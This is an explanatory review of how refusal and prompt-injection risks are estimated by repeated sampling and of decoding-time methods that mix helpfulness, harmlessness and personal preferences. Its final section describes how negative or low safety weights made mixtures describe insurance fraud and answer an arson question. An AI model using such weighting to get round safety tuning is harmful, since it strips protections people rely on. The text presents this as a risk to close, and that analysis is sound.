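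The estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer draws. They also varied widely with wording. One rephrased question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated risk for Qwen2.5 7B from 0.02% to 45%, although nobody had designed the new wording as an attack. Taking more draws from a single wording can therefore miss most of the risk. The method also requires access to the weights, and the experiments covered only single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

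*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test to large-scale use. It estimates the probability of a bad answer for each test request, measures how quickly the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests, and extends the trend, for example from 1,000 requests to 100,000. According to the paper, the forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test requests.

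### How developers and evaluation bodies sample

Anthropic has published attack results by number of attempts for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, very strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to the AI news site The Decoder. If every attack had the same 4.7% chance on each attempt, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The reported 63% is much lower, so the model seems to resist some attacks almost every time.

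VentureBeat, citing the system card (the safety report Anthropic publishes with a model), reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, they succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts worked.

Capability tests also use repeated sampling. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports eight independent attempts per model and condition on a biology prediction task. Eight attempts show the typical spread of a model's performance, but a failure that occurs in 1% of attempts would appear at least once in only about 8% of such sets.

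Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt than through direct access without a system prompt. A refusal rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and settings.

The number of samples researchers recommend depends on what they want to measure. Larsen suggests at least three answers per request, because the majority label among three matched the majority among all 20 about 95% of the time. But a model that complies in eight of 20 runs can still have "refuse" as its majority label. Broadwater found that estimates settled after 20 to 50 samples per prompt, yet 50 samples have only about a 5% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers. These sample sizes suit comparisons between models better than searches for rare dangerous answers.

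Official guidance is still at an early stage. In its 2026 request for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". Separate NIST work on statistics notes that running more trials per question makes estimates more precise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the EU, the UK and the US. Its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises weighing statistical power against cost when choosing the number of trials. The guide excludes refusal testing and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

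## Serving different preferences from one model

People want different and sometimes conflicting things from a chatbot. One user may want the fullest possible answer to a medical question, while another wants a cautious one. Advocates of inference-time methods see it as an advantage that an operator can change the weight given to each goal from one request to the next.

If a developer trains a separate model for every preference, the number of models grows quickly with the number of goals. When users can set the weight of each goal in steps of 10%, two goals allow 11 combinations, three allow 66 and five allow 1,001. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tune one model per goal and combine the models during generation, so five goals need only five models.

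### Multiplying models tuned for different goals

Their method, multi-objective decoding, follows from the formula for the reward-weighted distribution. Suppose a developer tunes the same reference model once for helpfulness, r₁, and once for harmlessness, r₂, using the same λ both times. If the tuning reaches its targets, the two models are

π₁(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(λ r₁(x, y)) / Z₁(x)

π₂(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(λ r₂(x, y)) / Z₂(x)

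Let w₁ and w₂ be a user's preference weights, which add up to 1. Raising each model's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

π₁(y | x)^w₁ · π₂(y | x)^w₂ ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(λ (w₁ r₁(x, y) + w₂ r₂(x, y)))

The reference probability keeps a power of 1 because the weights add up to 1, and the Z terms drop out because they are the same for every answer. The right-hand side is the reward-weighted distribution for the weighted sum of the two rewards. The operator therefore gets the distribution that training on the weighted sum would have aimed for, without more training or access to the reward models.

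In practice the program applies the rule to each next token. Suppose the helpful model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the harmless model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the products are √(0.8 × 0.3) = 0.49 and √(0.2 × 0.7) = 0.37, which rescale to probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. If the user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, the probabilities become 0.72 and 0.28.

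The token-by-token version is only approximate because it doesn't account for how much the models' later predictions will differ. Suppose two models each begin with A or B equally often. After A, both always finish the same way. After B, there are two possible endings, and each model produces a different one 90% of the time. With equal weights, the product is 0.5 for the answer that begins with A and √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15 for each answer that begins with B. The whole-answer target therefore begins with A 62.5% of the time (0.5 out of 0.8), whereas the token rule chooses A only 50% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding one token at a time may reduce quality.

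Shi and colleagues compared multi-objective decoding with rewarded soups, which also tunes one model per goal but then averages the models' parameters in proportion to the preference weights. Rewarded soups runs only one merged model, but they prove that the best model for a mixture of goals may not be one of these averages. With three equally weighted goals (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour), multi-objective decoding achieved 12.8% more reward than rewarded soups. Retraining for each set of weights still balanced harmlessness against humour better than multi-objective decoding, and did slightly better in a separate test of helpfulness and safety.

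Shi and colleagues also combined three differently tuned models from the Tülu 2 family, which is possible as long as the models share a vocabulary. The figures are percentages:

| Model or mixture | Maths problems solved | Coding problems solved | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code model, 7B | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Safety model, 13B | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| General feedback model, 13B | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
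| Equal mixture | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| 75% code, 10% safety, 15% general | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.58 |

The mixture in the last row solved more coding problems than the code model alone, but the equal mixture solved fewer than any of the three models. A user who changes a weight therefore cannot count on a result between those of the individual models.

Multi-objective decoding also has to run every model for every token. At two bytes per parameter, three 7-billion-parameter models take up 42 gigabytes, compared with 14 for one. Shi and colleagues suggest storing one copy of the shared parameters and a small set of changes for each goal. This saves memory, but the model still has to run once per goal for every token.

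### One reward model for each goal, or one for all

*GenARM* leaves the large model untuned and trains a small reward model for each goal instead. As in its single-goal version, each reward model gives every possible next token a probability. The operator multiplies the language model's probability for token z by all of them:

π(z | x, s) ∝ π_ref(z | x, s) · p₁(z | x, s)^(λ w₁) · p₂(z | x, s)^(λ w₂)

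Suppose a user makes a doubtful request, and the language model gives "Sure" a probability of 60% and "Sorry" 40%. The helpfulness reward model gives them 80% and 20%, and the harmlessness reward model gives them 10% and 90%. With λ = 1, "Sure" gets a final probability of 75% if helpfulness has a weight of 0.8, 50% if the weights are equal, and 25% if harmlessness has a weight of 0.8.

With GPT-4 as judge, GenARM achieved better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than rewarded soups, and roughly matched reinforcement learning run separately for each weighting of the two goals. Two 7-billion-parameter reward models could also steer a 65-billion-parameter model that the researchers lacked the resources to train.

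GenARM trains its reward models separately, so they don't learn how to trade one goal against another, which *PARM* identifies as a weakness. *PARM* trains a single reward model that takes the preference weights as an input. Most of the model's parameters are the same for all preferences, but each layer it adjusts includes a 4 × 4 matrix that depends on the preference weights. At every training step, the developer draws random preference weights, sets the matrices accordingly, and trains the reward model on comparisons for all the goals, counting each goal in proportion to its weight. An operator can then enter any weights without further training. However, adding a new goal requires retraining the reward model, whereas a GenARM operator can train one more reward model and leave the others unchanged.

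Lin, Jiang and colleagues, who developed PARM, tested four methods on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, with 11 settings between pure helpfulness and pure harmlessness. The hypervolume is the area between a method's trade-off curve and a fixed reference point when the two rewards are plotted against each other. The last column shows the two rewards weighted by the user's preferences and averaged across the settings.

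| Method | Models trained | Models run during generation | Hypervolume | Preference-weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 2 language models | 1 merged model | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 2 language models | 2 language models | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | 2 reward models | 1 language model, 2 reward models | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| PARM | 1 reward model | 1 language model, 1 reward model | 113.38 | 2.59 |

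GenARM encloses a larger area than multi-objective decoding but has the lowest preference-weighted reward. So it could reach good combinations of rewards, but often not the one the user asked for. The last column is an imperfect test of this, because a method that ignored the weights and earned high rewards on both goals would also do well. All the scores come from two existing reward models, not from human ratings.

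PARM runs fewer reward models than GenARM, but its generation time doesn't fall in proportion because both methods still have to run the language model. With three goals and a 7-billion-parameter language model, PARM took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens, compared with 48 for GenARM.

### When nobody knows the weights

These methods all assume someone can supply the preference weights, but few users could say whether they want 60% or 70% helpfulness. The weights also have no fixed meaning. If one reward model's scores vary three times as much as another's, equal weights give the first roughly three times the influence. In multi-objective decoding, equal weights also give unequal influence if the developer used a larger λ for one model than for the other.

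Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, note that the weights are often unknown and that a person's demographic group does not reliably predict them. Their method looks for an answer that does well under the least favourable weights:

maximise over π the minimum over w of λ · Σ w_g V_g(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here V_g(π) is the expected reward for goal g if π chooses the next block of text and the reference model finishes the answer. The program draws 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens, estimates each block's value for every goal, and shifts weight towards the goals with the lowest values. It then keeps the block with the highest weighted value. Suppose one block has values of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and another has 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the first block scores higher, 0.60 to 0.55. But harmlessness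 is the lower value for both blocks, so the least favourable weighting puts all the weight on harmlessness, and the program keeps the second block.

Son and colleagues compared each method's answers with those of the untouched model, using GPT-4o to judge helpfulness and harmlessness. A method won a prompt if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower of the untouched model's two.

| Method | Win rate on the worse score | Seconds per 100 tokens |
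|---|---|---|
| Robust decoding | 59.1% | 3.28 |
| Model trained to imitate robust decoding | 57.9% | 0.32 |
| Block selection with equal weights | 57.6% | 3.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on both rewards | 54.6% | 0.32 |
| DPO on both rewards | 52.8% | 0.32 |

The lead over equal weights is only 1.5 points, and each win rate would have a margin of error of about three points even if the judge saw all 1,024 of the paper's test prompts. The imitating model did nearly as well in a tenth of the time, which suggests that when one compromise has to serve everyone, a developer may as well train it into the model. Worst-case weighting also requires the goals to be scored on comparable scales. Adding ten points to every harmlessness score would not change which response a weighted sum favors, but it would make helpfulness the lowest-scoring goal on almost every prompt.

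### Adapting to one person

*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) uses the expected-reward rule to guide tokens, which makes it easy to combine goals. The expected value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their expected values, so the operator can train one value function per goal and add their weighted outputs during generation. The exact rule doesn't allow this, because the average of e^(λ × reward) for a sum of rewards is not generally the product of the separate averages.

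For summaries that had to be accurate, complete and concise, the combined value functions did better than rewarded soups and reinforcement learning on the sum of the three rewards. The reinforcement learning approach kept switching between goals during training. Han and colleagues showed that adjusting a single setting could make answers steadily shorter or more formal. The method needs only a model's next-token scores. Using the five highest scores from GPT-3.5, it raised the success rate on a property-search tool from 62.8% to 84.5%.

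Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, let the user describe a preference in words. Their reward model gives each of the ten most likely tokens a list of scores for different features, and converts the description into a weight for each feature. One reward model can therefore handle preferences that were missing from its training data. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the unguided model on two sets of prompts:

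| Method | Win rate, P-Soups prompts | Win rate, HelpSteer2 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| *All three goals at once* | | |
| Rewarded soups | 59% | 51% |
| Multi-objective decoding | 74% | 59% |
| Describing the preference in the prompt | 76% | 60% |
| PAD | 78% | 69% |
| Personalised soups | 81% | 68% |
| *One goal at a time* | | |
| Describing the preference in the prompt | 78% | 75% |
| PAD | 84% | 80% |

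Personalised soups, which merges several trained models, did about as well as PAD on all three goals, though reward models scored its answers much lower. Prompting came within six points of PAD in three of the four comparisons. PAD takes two to three times as long as ordinary generation and needs 17 gigabytes of extra memory, so an operator would want to try a system prompt first.

The preferences in these tests were artificial. A line of text specified what the simulated user wanted, such as humorous answers, and the judge knew what that line asked for. Real people are less consistent, and *EXACT* starts from the observation that one person's preferences can differ by topic. It infers them from choices between pairs of answers instead of asking for weights. It outperformed other decoding methods, most clearly when a user's prompts covered varied subjects.

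More recent methods store a direction in the model's hidden states for each user and shift those states along it during generation. *UPSHIFT* (2026) tested one such method on 40 simulated users. For five of them, it also compared the effects of the user's own direction and directions taken from other users. Stronger steering did not necessarily widen the gap between these effects, so a method can change a model a lot without making it suit a particular person better.

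*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) goes further towards real use with an assistant designed to run on a phone. The assistant stores a small direction for each user and came close to the results of reinforcement learning in situations outside its training data. Participants in a user study reported that it adapted early and then became more predictable. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, though, and the paper describes its long-term test as a check on stability, not proof that the method would work in the real world.

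Stronger evidence would come from people using such a system for their own requests over several weeks and choosing between answers without knowing which method produced them. The comparisons should include the unadjusted model, a system prompt in which the user describes what they want, and the same method with another user's settings. If the system beat only the unadjusted model, the guidance might be improving answers for everyone. Beating another user's settings would show that the method had learned something about the individual, and beating the system prompt would justify its extra computation. Differences may be small, and detecting a 55% preference reliably takes about 780 independent choices. Researchers would also need to report how many choices each person had to make before the adjustment helped, and whether it still helped when the topic changed.

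### A weight that users should not control

If an operator can change the safety weight for each request, a user could also turn it down. PARM's example is a request for help with insurance fraud. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model refused. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed ways to commit the fraud. With equal weights, it offered to reduce the risk of getting caught but recommended accurate claims and valid documents.

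Weights can also be negative. Shi and colleagues raised the weight on the helpful model to 5 and gave the safety-tuned model a weight of −4. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the mixture gave an enthusiastic answer to a question about arson. They point out that this didn't require training an unsafe model, because a model tuned to be safe also contains the information needed to produce unsafe responses. A company that lets customers mix its models should therefore reject negative weights.

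Son and colleagues argue that a system should never neglect safety, but also should not refuse to provide any information at all. A fixed minimum weight on harmlessness would prevent users from switching that goal off, but a large gain on one goal could still make up for a loss on another in the weighted sum. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, an answer that scores 4 points higher on helpfulness and 5 points lower on harmlessness comes out 1.3 points ahead. An operator could instead let users adjust only matters of taste, such as length, formality and humour, and use a separate safety filter, such as the one Einbinder and colleagues designed, with the same threshold for everyone.
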